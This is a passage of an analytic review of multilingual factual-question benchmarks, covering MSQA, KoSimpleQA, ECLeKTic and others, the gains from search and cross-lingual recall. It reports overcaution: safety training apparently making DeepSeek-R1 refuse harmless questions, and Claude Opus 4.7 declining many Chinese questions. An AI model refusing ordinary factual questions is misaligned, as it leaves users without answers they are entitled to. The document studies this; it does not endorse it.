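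A model that does very badly on a hard test can gain a lot from an easier one in any language, so the last column doesn't measure how much each developer worked on Chinese. For example, o1-mini's score rose by 33 points, almost as much as R1's. On the log-odds scale of the Rasch model, which allows for the difficulty of the questions, it rose by 2.2, more than DeepSeek-V3's 1.9.

Two of DeepSeek's scores closely match those of He and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 59.3% in their run and 58.7% in DeepSeek's, and o1-mini scored 39.5% and 40.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46.2% in their run but 55.4% in DeepSeek's. DeepSeek used the October 2024 version of the model, and He and colleagues may have used an earlier one. In their run it declined to answer 27.4% of the questions, so a version that guessed more often could have scored several points higher for that reason alone.

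*SimpleVQA* (2025), a test of factual questions about images, shows a similar split. Doubao's image model got 51.1% right in Chinese and 28.5% in English, while GPT-4o got 48.7% and 45.7%. On history and culture, Doubao had an F-score of 44.9 for Chinese topics and 23.7 for European and American ones, while GPT-4o had 29.6 and 37.5. Each model did better on its developer's part of the world, which again suggests that the difference comes partly from which facts a model has learned.

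Scores from mid-2025 onwards have a further problem, because the questions have been online long enough to end up in training data. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) includes a check for this. The researchers gave models the first 80% of each SimpleQA question and counted how often they completed the rest word for word. Most models did so for 10% to 23% of the questions, but a Qwen3 model from July 2025 did so for 38%. Given only the first 60%, it still completed 10% of the questions, while no other model completed more than about 3%. This suggests that the Qwen3 model saw some of the questions in training but doesn't prove it, because the model is also much larger than the others, which may make it better at guessing the wording.

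If a model was trained on SimpleQA's questions but not those in the Chinese test, its English score is inflated and can't be fairly compared with its Chinese score. Alibaba's Chinese questions are also public, so training on them can inflate the Chinese score in the same way. DeepSeek-V3's 68.0% on the Chinese test is probably not inflated, because its main training data ends in July 2024, before Alibaba published the test.

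### When a model refuses to answer

DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3 and trained it further to reason. R1 scored 5.2 points higher than V3 on SimpleQA but 4.3 points lower on Chinese SimpleQA. An explanation attributed to DeepSeek is that safety training made R1 refuse some of the Chinese questions. The discussion of results beside DeepSeek's table doesn't confirm this, since it doesn't mention the drop or give the number of refusals.

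The explanation is still plausible. If the extra training had simply made R1 forget facts, its English score would probably have fallen too. The final stage of training could also have produced refusals, because DeepSeek used a reward model to reward R1 for safe responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says this reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Refusing is an easy way to give a safe response, so a model trained like this may well start refusing harmless questions that resemble risky ones.

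*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that R1 refuses prompts that are politically sensitive in China, and describes this as a notable departure from the safeguards in other models. But such prompts should be rare in Chinese SimpleQA, because He and colleagues ran the finished questions through their own safety filter. For refusals to explain the drop, R1 would have to refuse many ordinary-looking questions. If it matched V3's accuracy of 68% on the questions it answered, it would have to refuse about 190 of the 3,000, or 6.3%. That many refusals is possible, and anyone with R1's answers could count them.

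Closed-book accuracy can understate what a model has stored when the model refuses to answer or says "I don't know". This doesn't only affect R1. He and colleagues compared ten models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and nine had a lower F-score afterwards. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 56.7 to 50.2 and Baichuan2-7B from 26.3 to 14.0. He and colleagues interpret these drops as a loss of factual accuracy, but Baichuan2-7B also declined to answer 21.8% of the questions, so some of its drop may come from refusals.

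The effect of refusals on the search gain depends on whether they continue once search is on. Suppose a model would score 68% from memory and 85% with search if it never refused, a gain of 17 points. If it refuses 6.3% of the questions, spread evenly over those it knows and those it doesn't, its score from memory falls to 63.7%. If it refuses the same questions with search on, it scores 79.6% and the gain is 15.9 points, close to the original 17. If it answers them with search on, the gain is 21.3 points, but more than 4 of those points come from questions it could already have answered from memory.

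The "correct given attempted" score leaves out refusals, but they can still skew it, because a model may refuse more often on topics it knows badly or well. It helps to read a sample of the responses graded "not attempted", because "I don't know" and "I can't discuss that" get the same grade, but only the first suggests that the model doesn't know the fact.

The tester also needs to record how they ran the model. DeepSeek's official service adds a filter outside the model. It checks each user's message against a list of keywords, and if one matches, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the exchange and the service may withdraw the answer. One of the review standards is compliance with local policies and laws. Running R1's downloaded weights on your own computer avoids this filter, so the same question could count as correct there and as not attempted on the official service.

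The version of R1 matters for the same reason. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), the original R1 tended to handle sensitive questions by withholding facts or avoiding certain terms, while R1-0528 (May 2025) answered with official positions. If a question asks for a fact that the official position contradicts, the original's answer might count as not attempted and R1-0528's as incorrect. R1-0528 would then have the same closed-book accuracy as the original but a lower F-score.

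## Testing short factual questions in many languages

Refusals complicate comparisons in other languages too. Chen and colleagues published MSQA, a test in 11 languages, in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer 38.8% of the questions and scored six times as high in French as in Chinese. Search raised scores by less than 5 points.

### Questions from local sources

MSQA has 1,064 questions, with 151 in English, 150 in Chinese, and 80 to 95 in each of French, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Korean, Japanese, Thai, Malay and Indonesian. Native speakers wrote them from sources such as Japan's National Diet Library, the French legal database Légifrance and regional web forums. One of the Russian questions is where and when the first congress of Tver's local-government doctors opened (Tver, June 7, 1871). One of the Malay questions is how many times mourners strike a gong at a Murut Kolor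 funeral.

The answers had to meet much the same conditions as in SimpleQA, and every question came with a link to a source. Inspectors fluent in the language then checked the answer, usually against one or two more sources. The team also ran GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao on each question five times. Questions that the models answered correctly in more than three runs went to human reviewers, who could revise them, replace them or move them to an easier category. This filter was looser than the one for Chinese SimpleQA because easy questions could stay in.

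The checks may not have caught every error. Chen and colleagues' table of sample questions gives 1916 as the year Brazil became a kingdom, but the correct year is 1815. This could be a misprint in the table, but if the test itself has the wrong year, a model that finds the correct one through search would be marked wrong.

### Scores in 11 languages

Chen and colleagues ran 21 models on every question five times without search. These are the F-scores of seven of them:

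| Model | All languages | French | Japanese | Chinese | Not attempted, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 79.7 | 52.8 | 56.8 | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 48.0 | 44.5 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 | 67.8 | 35.5 | 43.9 | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.8 | 55.1 | 34.9 | 50.9 | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 68.9 | 42.0 | 11.3 | 38.8% |
| Doubao-2.0-Pro-H | 44.3 | 48.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 3.1% |
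| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.2 | 34.7 | 10.3 | 27.0 | 9.8% |

Japanese was the worst language for 18 of the 21 models, but its questions are harder, so it's safer to compare models within one language than across languages. Doubao was only 1 point behind Gemini in Chinese but 25 points behind in Japanese. Most languages have 80 to 95 questions, which gives a score near 50 a standard error of about 5 points, so a 5-point gap between two models in Korean, for example, could easily be chance. Running each model five times barely reduces this error, because the questions are the same each time.

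As with Chinese SimpleQA, a good score on one test didn't guarantee a good score on another. Among the models that Chen and colleagues compared across tests, a version of Qwen3.5-Plus came second on both SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA but eighth on MSQA, while GPT-5.2 came seventh on SimpleQA but third on MSQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the uneven scores to how much text about each culture was in the models' training data. That's plausible, but they couldn't measure it because they had no access to the data.

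Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers, including its own. Human annotators checked 600 of its decisions and agreed with 98%, both overall and for Gemini's own answers. Favouritism is therefore very unlikely to explain Gemini's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5. The check didn't cover English or Chinese, and it tested only whether Gemini could tell correct answers from other responses, not whether it could tell wrong answers from refusals.

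### Does Claude Opus 4.7 lack the facts or decline to answer?

Chen and colleagues report the share of questions Claude Opus 4.7 didn't attempt only for the whole test, so its Chinese score of 11.3 could come from missing knowledge, refusals to answer, or both. There are two reasons to suspect refusals. Opus 4.7 got 64.5% of the questions it attempted right, a rate that only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat. The previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 in Chinese, and the new version probably didn't lose that much knowledge. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the Thai score also fell, from 51.0 to 16.9, while the Portuguese score rose from 50.0 to 67.3.

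The published scores also give some information about how often Opus 4.7 declined to answer in different languages. If F is the F-score in a language and n is the share of questions declined, the share correct is F × (1 − n/2). If Opus 4.7 had declined equally often in every language, its F-scores would imply that it got 36.4% of the whole test right. It actually got 39.5% right, so it must have declined more often in the languages where its F-score is low. Even if it declined every question it missed in Thai, Russian, Malay and Japanese, it must also have declined more than half of the Chinese questions to produce the published totals.

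So refusals must be a large part of the explanation, but the calculation can't show how many of the Chinese answers the model knew. If it declined 60% of the Chinese questions, it got only about 20% of the rest right, which would suggest that it also lacks many of the facts. If it declined 90%, it got about 62% of the rest right, close to its rate on the whole test. Rerunning the test with an instruction to guess, like the one Epoch AI now uses, would show which case is closer to the truth.

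Until someone does that, the 11.3 is little evidence of Opus 4.7's knowledge of China. It does indicate how well the model would answer a Chinese user's questions without search, at least when they are this obscure.

### KoSimpleQA and the effect of reasoning

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) measured refusals separately in two languages with *KoSimpleQA*, a published set of 938 questions about Korean culture, from traditional holidays to television variety shows. Annotators from two crowdsourcing platforms wrote the questions, and each platform's annotators checked the other's work. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of four commercial models got it wrong. One of the four was a HyperCLOVA X model made by Naver, the Korean internet company where several of the researchers work.

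Naver also made the best open-weight model tested, HCX SEED-14B. With 14 billion parameters, it got 31.6% of the questions right, twice the 15.6% of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which is five times its size. On the English SimpleQA, Llama came first and HCX SEED-14B eighth.

Ko and colleagues then translated the questions into English by machine, with one round of human checking. They ran three of the models in both languages, with and without reasoning, meaning that the model works through intermediate steps in writing before it answers. The table shows the share correct, with the share not attempted in brackets:

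| Model | Korean | Korean, with reasoning | English | English, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B | 31.6% (6.1%) | 34.0% (1.6%) | 8.5% (44.9%) | 15.3% (0.6%) |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 17.2% (1.2%) | 16.1% (0.9%) | 14.9% (1.7%) | 15.3% (1.6%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% (1.0%) | 12.5% (1.0%) | 14.5% (1.6%) | 14.9% (2.1%) |

HCX SEED-14B declined 6.1% of the questions in Korean and 44.9% in English. With reasoning on, it attempted almost every English question but still got only 15.3% right, compared with 34.0% in Korean. Most of the gap between its Korean and English scores remained even when it rarely declined. The same could be true of Claude Opus 4.7 in Chinese.

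Ko and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model express knowledge that it fails to express in its weaker language, but the evidence for this is weak. HCX SEED-14B correctly answered 15.4% of the English questions it attempted, both with and without reasoning. The simplest explanation is that with reasoning it stopped declining questions and answered the extra ones about as well as the others. If it had been declining the questions it was least sure of, however, keeping the same accuracy would itself be an improvement, so their conclusion could still be right. Qwen3-32B improved by 2.0 points in Korean, its weaker language on these questions, and by 0.4 in English, but differences this small on 938 questions may be due to chance. EXAONE hardly changed in either language.

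They also argue that training on Korean text matters more than model size, but their table supports this only in part. Kanana 1.5 8B, another Korean model, got 27.7% right, but Google's multilingual Gemma 3 27B got 28.3%, and the Korean EXAONE 4.0 32B got only 17.2%. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in French, though with only 84 questions. CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered 11 correctly (13.1%), while the similar-sized Qwen3-1.7B answered 3 (3.6%).

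Refusal rates are also harder to compare across these tests because Ko and colleagues count fewer responses as not attempted. If a model wrongly claims that no record of something exists, they mark the response incorrect.

### General and local questions in nine languages

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* introduces KoLasSimpleQA (2025), a test that uses Wikipedia's language versions to pick out local facts. It has 2,147 questions in Hungarian, Czech, Serbian, Russian, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Arabic and Vietnamese. It includes 841 language-specific questions and 1,306 general questions from the articles with the most language versions. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and native speakers answered them independently, using a search engine if needed. The researchers kept a question only if two annotators confirmed GPT-4o's answer.

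Twelve models answered without search. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap between the two kinds of question matters more now than the scores themselves. These are the F-scores of four of them:

| Model | General, average | Language-specific, average | Language-specific, Chinese | Language-specific, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 37.6 | 24.0 | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3 | 30.8 | 52.4 | 25.3 |
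| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.1 | 30.1 | 34.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2 | 20.6 | 23.7 | 20.7 |

Much of the gap of more than 50 points for most of these models may be due to the obscurity of the facts rather than the language. Articles with versions in dozens of languages cover famous subjects such as the Nile, and one of the general questions is which continent the Nile flows through. A typical language-specific question is where the Czech Josef Köferl was born. Questions about minor English villages might well produce a similar gap in English, but the test has no English-specific questions for comparison.

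DeepSeek-R1, which has a Chinese developer, scored twice as high as GPT-4o on the Chinese questions but well below it on the Korean ones. GPT-4o's lead on the language-specific average is somewhat suspect because it also wrote and filtered the questions and graded the answers.

The researchers also split the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into steps. When these models answered a general question wrongly or not at all, they had often reached the right answer while reasoning and then abandoned it. This happened much less often on language-specific questions, which suggests that the models usually hadn't stored the fact. If so, more reasoning won't help much, and the fact has to come from outside the model.

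A model that searched only when its confidence was low would skip the search on many local questions it would get wrong. In KoLasSimpleQA, the average calibration error was 13 points on general questions and 50 on language-specific ones. This is partly because the language-specific questions are harder, and a model that always states 90% confidence has a larger calibration error when it gets fewer answers right. On MSQA, the error ranged from 34 points for GPT-5.2 to 68 for Qwen3-Next, and most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence.

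### Search and translation on MSQA

Neither KoLasSimpleQA nor KoSimpleQA includes a run with search. Chen and colleagues did one, and crossed it with translation into English:

| | Original language | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 21.1 | 25.5 |
| With search | 25.9 | 25.8 |

Search added 4.8 points in the original language, and translating the question without search added 4.4. After translation, search added only 0.3 points, so doing both was no better than search alone.

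One possible reason is that few of the answers were available in English, since Chen and colleagues found English evidence for only 43 of the 913. They don't say whether the system also searched in English after translation, but if it did, it would have found few of the local pages. They describe their check for English evidence as conservative, and it can't rule out that the models had seen the answers in training.

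The 4.4-point gain from translation is harder to explain, because a translated question contains hardly any new information. The model must have stored some of these answers but failed to recall them in the original language. The gain conflicts with KoLasSimpleQA, where translation into English helped on general questions but usually hurt on language-specific ones. KoSimpleQA suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model, since asking in English raised Qwen3-32B's score by 4.0 points and lowered HCX SEED-14B's by 23.1. Chen and colleagues don't name the models behind the four scores in the table, so their average may combine gains for some models with losses for others.

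The paper gives some results for individual models with search, on the questions as originally written. GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. The team left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on the main test, because they couldn't connect it to their search system.

These scores don't match the main results. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 39.0% right on the main test, more than twice its score here. The 21.1 in the table is also below the lowest score among the 21 models on the main test, 24.9%. The search experiment must have used harder questions, a different prompt or stricter scoring, but Chen and colleagues don't say which. If it used only the hardest questions, search could help more on MSQA as a whole than it did in this experiment.

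The paper offers two explanations for the small gains: search engines index many local sources poorly, and models fail to use the evidence they get. The second is plausible because the prompt told the models to weigh the search results against their own memory and give whichever answer they judged best, so an overconfident model may well keep its wrong answer. Counting how often the search results contained the right answer would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report this. Another way is to give the model the page the annotator used to write the question, since MSQA includes a link for every question. If accuracy rose sharply, that would point to poor search results as the cause.

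### Why search added so much more in Chinese SimpleQA

On Chinese SimpleQA, retrieval raised the F-scores of seven models by 22 to 55 points. Models that start lower have more room to improve, so gains are easier to compare as a share of the possible improvement. On Chinese SimpleQA, GPT-4o gained 22.1 of a possible 40.3 points (55%), and Qwen2.5-3B gained 67% of its possible points. On MSQA, search in the original language added 4.8 of a possible 78.9 points (6%).

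The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Chinese SimpleQA | MSQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the questions | Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and similar | Local archives, institutions, media and forums, as well as encyclopedias |
| Check against search results | Questions with conflicting results dropped | Doubtful questions sent back for revision |
| Search system | Google, through LlamaIndex | One web-search system, not named |
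| Models | Seven from 2024 | A small group, including GPT-5.2, Doubao-2.0-lite and DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Languages | Chinese | 11 |

The source of the questions is the most convincing explanation. A fact taken from Baidu Baike has an obvious page for a search engine to find, and Chinese SimpleQA also left out questions on which its own search system returned conflicting results. The number of gong strokes at a Murut funeral may appear on only one suitable page, on a site that few others link to. But no one has tested this explanation directly. The English-evidence check shows that most MSQA answers are hard to find in English, but it did not measure how easily a search engine finds them in Thai.

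The search system could also explain some of the difference, as it did on BrowseComp-Plus, but neither Alibaba nor Chen and colleagues report testing their questions with a second search system.

Differences between the models probably matter less. The MSQA models are newer, and there's no obvious reason why GPT-5.2 should be much worse than Qwen2.5-3B at reading an answer off a page. Models may differ, though, in how often they use the page's answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training, and this may depend on the prompt. No model appears in both experiments, so the effects of the models can't be separated from those of the questions.

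A small experiment would largely show why the gains differ. A tester could run the same model, with the same search system and prompt, on the 150 Chinese questions from MSQA and 150 questions from Chinese SimpleQA. If the gain were still ten times as large on the Chinese SimpleQA questions, the questions would be the cause. Until then, anyone who quotes either gain as the effect of search should say which kind of question it applies to.

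### African and South Asian facts

MSQA includes no African or South Asian language. Three other tests from 2026 cover facts from those regions, but each was run either with web search or without it, not both, so none of them shows how much search improves accuracy.

The largest of these tests is *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which covers English and 19 Indian languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions from Indian textbooks, exam guides and law books. Human reviewers then removed 20% to 25% of the questions that had passed the automatic checks, which shows that those checks weren't enough on their own. GPT-5.4 Mini translated the remaining 3,471 questions into the Indian languages. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 86.9% of the English versions right and Google's Gemma 4 31B got 62.2%. Gemini's score is probably inflated, since it wrote and checked the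 questions.

In Hindi, Gemma 4 scored 66.9%, while Sarvam 30B, a model trained specially on Indian languages, scored about 39%. Local training doesn't guarantee an advantage on local facts, despite the Korean results. Jain and colleagues report that Gemma 4 won in every Indian language they evaluated, but some of its scores look wrong. Its reported score on the 233 art questions in Tamil is 64.1%, which no whole number of correct answers would give. Its Assamese scores are also 4.7 to 5.8 points higher than its Tamil scores in all nine subjects, when chance alone should make the gap vary more. The Hindi scores don't have this problem.

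In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics. They asked each question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and also asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models correctly answered an average of 20% of the questions about Nigeria and about 50% of those about the other two countries. In Yorùbá, the average for Nigeria was 11%. No model, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, got more than 31% of the Nigerian questions right in any language.

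These facts are public, mostly in the tables of PDF reports. Afolabi and colleagues suggest retrieval from official tables as the remedy but didn't test it. The result of such a test would depend heavily on whether the system found and read a single health survey report, because 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from it. The gain from search could therefore be very large or close to zero, and either result would be weak evidence of how well search works in Yorùbá generally.

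How well a model recalls facts about a country also depends on the type of fact. Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about all 54 African countries. It got 96% right on culture and 98% on politics, but only 26% on statistics. The culture questions cover well-known facts such as landmarks, so the 96% doesn't contradict the much lower scores on MSQA.

*Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) is a small test of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with web search, with no comparison run without search. The questions were in English, French and Portuguese and covered facts about companies in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Senegal and Mozambique, such as whether Safaricom is operating and where its head office is. The researchers gave the model the top five web results and counted an answer only if the cited page supported it. The system answered 76% of the answerable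 questions in English, 88% in French and 80% in Portuguese.

So a single search can find local facts when a company or a directory has put them on an indexed page. The figures make the system look somewhat better than it is, because an item counted as answerable only if the researchers or one of the tested systems had found a page with the answer. Across all 252 items about real companies, the average falls from 78% to about 61%. The grading is also uncertain, because an AI judge did it and Gibba and colleagues say their check against human annotators failed to validate it, though a second AI judge agreed with the first almost every time.

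They also tested a multi-step research agent, which answered none of the 66 questions about named companies correctly. It never started any research on 45 of them, and on most of the others it reported on different companies. The agent is a single unreleased product, so its failure is weak evidence about browsing agents in general. The simple system also did well on 24 companies that the researchers had invented, declining to state any facts about them. Running the same model on the same questions with search switched off would cost very little, and would let researchers measure how much search improves accuracy on facts about African companies in three languages.

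## Checking whether a fact is missing or only hard to recall in one language

The voice actor Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. If a model names Meister when asked in German but gives a wrong name when asked in Korean, it has learned the fact, and translating the Korean question into German may be enough to get the right answer. If the model fails in German too, it has probably never learned the fact, and the Korean user needs search. Closed-book accuracy in Korean doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

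### The test step by step

Parallel questions can separate the two cases:

1. Collect facts that appear often in one language, the source language, and rarely in others. A model may have learned a world-famous fact separately in each language, so a right answer everywhere proves little.
2. Write a question about each fact in the source language, translate it, and have fluent speakers check the translation.
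3. Ask every question in both languages without search, with the same instruction about guessing.
4. Take the questions the model got right in the source language and compute the share it also got right in the other language. This share is the transfer score.

Here is an invented result for 200 questions from Thai sources:

| | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| Right in Thai | 72 | 48 |
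| Wrong in Thai | 10 | 70 |

The model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly in Thai (60%) and 82 in English (41%). It gets 72 right in both languages, so the transfer score is 72/120, or 60%. The 48 facts it gives only in Thai are hard to recall in English, and the 70 it gives in neither language are probably missing. The 10 it gives only in English may be lucky guesses or facts it learned from an English page.

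If search raised accuracy on the English questions from 41% to 90%, the gain would be 49 points. But asking the questions in Thai without search would have raised accuracy to 60%, so translation alone would have been enough to gain 19 of those points.

If a model gives each right answer 80% of the time in either language, a single run will produce a transfer score of about 80% even though language makes no difference. Asking the Thai questions twice shows how much of the shortfall is due to chance. A single wrong answer in Thai also doesn't prove that the fact is missing. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) had a model reason in the language of the question before answering. One attempt was right 44.6% of the time, but at least one of 13 attempts was right for 71.6% of the questions, though some of the extra right answers must be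 lucky guesses.

### ECLeKTic: facts from one language's Wikipedia

Diskind and colleagues took those questions from *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), a test that Google researchers built for this purpose. The researchers looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023, such as the German article on Meister. Gemini wrote a question from the first ten sentences of each article. Annotators removed general-knowledge questions and added context that a foreign reader would need, so a Hebrew question about "Survivor" became one about the Israeli version. Other annotators then corrected machine translations into the other 11 languages. This produced 384 questions, each in 12 languages.

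Goldman and colleagues also report overall success, the share of all questions that a model gets right in both the source language and the other language. Dividing it by the transfer score gives accuracy in the source language. The last three rows below come from Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, the current title of the paper with results for newer models on MultiLoKo. They use "transfer score" to mean overall success, both for the results in these rows and for those on MultiLoKo.

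| Model | Right in source language | Right in both (overall success) | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 51.3% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 50.9% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 23.7% | 53% |

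Gemini 2.0 Pro got 36% of the questions wrong even in the source language, and answered another 22% correctly only in that language. Translating questions into the source language could help with the 22%, but most of the 36% probably need search. Translation would make little difference for Qwen2.5 7B, which failed on 88% of the questions in the source language. When Goldman and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the transfer score levelled off at around 14 billion parameters, while overall success kept rising, mostly because the larger models knew more facts in the source language.

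Models transfer facts more easily between languages that share a script. Indonesian isn't related to German or Spanish, but it uses the Latin alphabet, and Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts between it and the European languages about as well as among the European languages themselves. The scores for single language pairs are less reliable because they are based on few questions. The highest, 100% from German to Indonesian, comes from at most 16 questions, and the lowest, 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese, from at most 28. *LiveCLKTBench* (2026) also finds that transfer depends strongly on how different the two languages are, and that it often works better in one direction than the other.

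Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints. Telling it to use its knowledge from other languages hardly changed the overall success rate (34.5% to 35.3%). Naming the source language raised the rate to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. With the article's text in the source language, the rate reached 94.3%. The model could read a German passage and answer in Korean, so most of its failures came from not recalling the fact.

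Small models may also have trouble reading an article in a different language from the question. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject. Only one contained the answer, and it was not in English. Commercial models such as GPT-5.5 did about equally well whether the question was in English or in that article's language, but three open-weight models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English.

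### Later scores

Google Research's *ECLeKTic* page gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an overall success of 52.6%, close to the 51.3% that Piratla and colleagues found. In *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026), the transfer score rises from 66.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, but the researchers doubt that the newer model is much better at transfer itself. On their own measure of transfer, the two models score 81.7 and 84.6, with overlapping error ranges. The researchers suspect that the newer model mainly recalls more in the source language. Better recall there could also raise the transfer score, if a model that recalls a fact more reliably in Hindi is also more likely to recall it in Hebrew.

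As with SimpleQA, newer models may have trained on the published questions, so they could have learned a German fact directly in Korean. Some of the missing Wikipedia articles may also have been written since 2023.

### Where recall fails inside the model

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, recalls facts. They tested 477 simple facts, such as a country's main religion, in English and five other languages. A model processes text in a series of layers, and they used a technique called the logit lens to see which word it would produce if it stopped at a given layer.

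The model answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly. When it did, the English answer typically ranked first around layer 21, and the word in the question's language replaced it only in the last few layers. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the model failed to translate it into the question's language. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never ranked first. Even if the model had translated every right English answer correctly, its accuracy would have risen only to about 38%.

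Lu and colleagues then changed the model's internal activity at both points, without retraining it. For the final step, they took the average difference in activity between translating a word and recalling a fact, and added it at layer 21. The model then converted 67.7% of its correct English answers correctly, up from 39.6%. For the earlier step, they averaged the activity from prompts containing five solved examples and added it at layer 3, which made the right English answer appear more often. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. The model must therefore have stored many of the facts it had failed to give. As a practical remedy, the method worked less well than simply putting five solved examples in the prompt.

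Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, also found failures in the final layers, but they described the earlier layers as language-independent rather than English-based. They bypassed the final layers with a linear shortcut, which improved accuracy and agreement between languages.

The finding that models recall facts through English may not hold for the facts in ECLeKTic. A country's main religion appears in plenty of English text, but a model may have no English answer to recall for a fact from a Hindi article with no English version.

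### A barrier or an unreliable memory?

*Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) describes such failures as knowledge barriers between languages. Piratla and colleagues argue that the model can usually access the fact but recalls it less reliably. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash is asked when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. It correctly answers 1992 in Hindi, and its answers in other languages are spread around that year. If the model could not access the fact, Piratla and colleagues would expect guesses from almost any period.

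Researchers asked each ECLeKTic question ten times per language, used a program to turn the answers into numbers representing their meaning, and compared the averages. For about 90% of the questions, they couldn't distinguish the source-language average from the average in the other languages.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model that knew nothing about Kreeda Bharti could still guess from the name that it was a modern Indian organisation and give years near 1992. Piratla and colleagues also looked separately at questions that ask for a year, and found that with ten answers per question, the gap in accuracy was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. But with only about 70 such questions, a gap of several points could easily go undetected. Unreliable recall probably explains a good part of the gap, but these results don't rule out a barrier for some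 facts.

Changing the training data gives more direct evidence. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every mention of certain people and things from a model's Persian training text, so any knowledge of them had to come from English. The transfer score into Persian was 39.9%, compared with the study's floor of 26.0% for a model without the knowledge. Allowing for that floor, only about a fifth of the English facts seem to have carried over.

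### Names

Names cause much of the difficulty. Piratla and colleagues report that keeping names in their original form in an otherwise translated question closed 60% to 70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) also traces part of the problem to matching names across scripts, and finds that the problem persists in models that reason before answering.

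An unfamiliar spelling doesn't always prevent recall. Piratla and colleagues found the name of Pavagadh, an Indian pilgrimage site, online only in Hindi, English and Korean, but models answered a question about it correctly in almost every language.

As an easy extra check, a tester can add the name's original spelling in brackets to the Korean question. If the model then answers correctly, it has the fact and was probably failing to recognise the name's Korean spelling.

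### Asking in English or another language

Without search, the usual remedy is to translate the question into English, with mixed results. On MSQA, translation helped about as much as search did. On ECLeKTic, Piratla and colleagues found that translation raised overall success from 23.7% to 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and by 2 to 3 points for the two Gemini 2.5 models, but lowered it by about 1 point for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

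Diskind and colleagues compared English with other choices on the same test. Their score is simply the share of answers that were right:

| How the model answered | Share right |
|---|---|
| Directly | 38.4% |
| After reasoning in the language of the question | 44.6% |
| By way of English | 47.6% |
| By way of the fact's source language | 51.0% |
| By way of a language it chose after considering where the fact came from | 53.1% |

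The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance, but both show higher accuracy than English. Letting the model choose raised accuracy from 44.5% to 56.2% even when the question was already in English.

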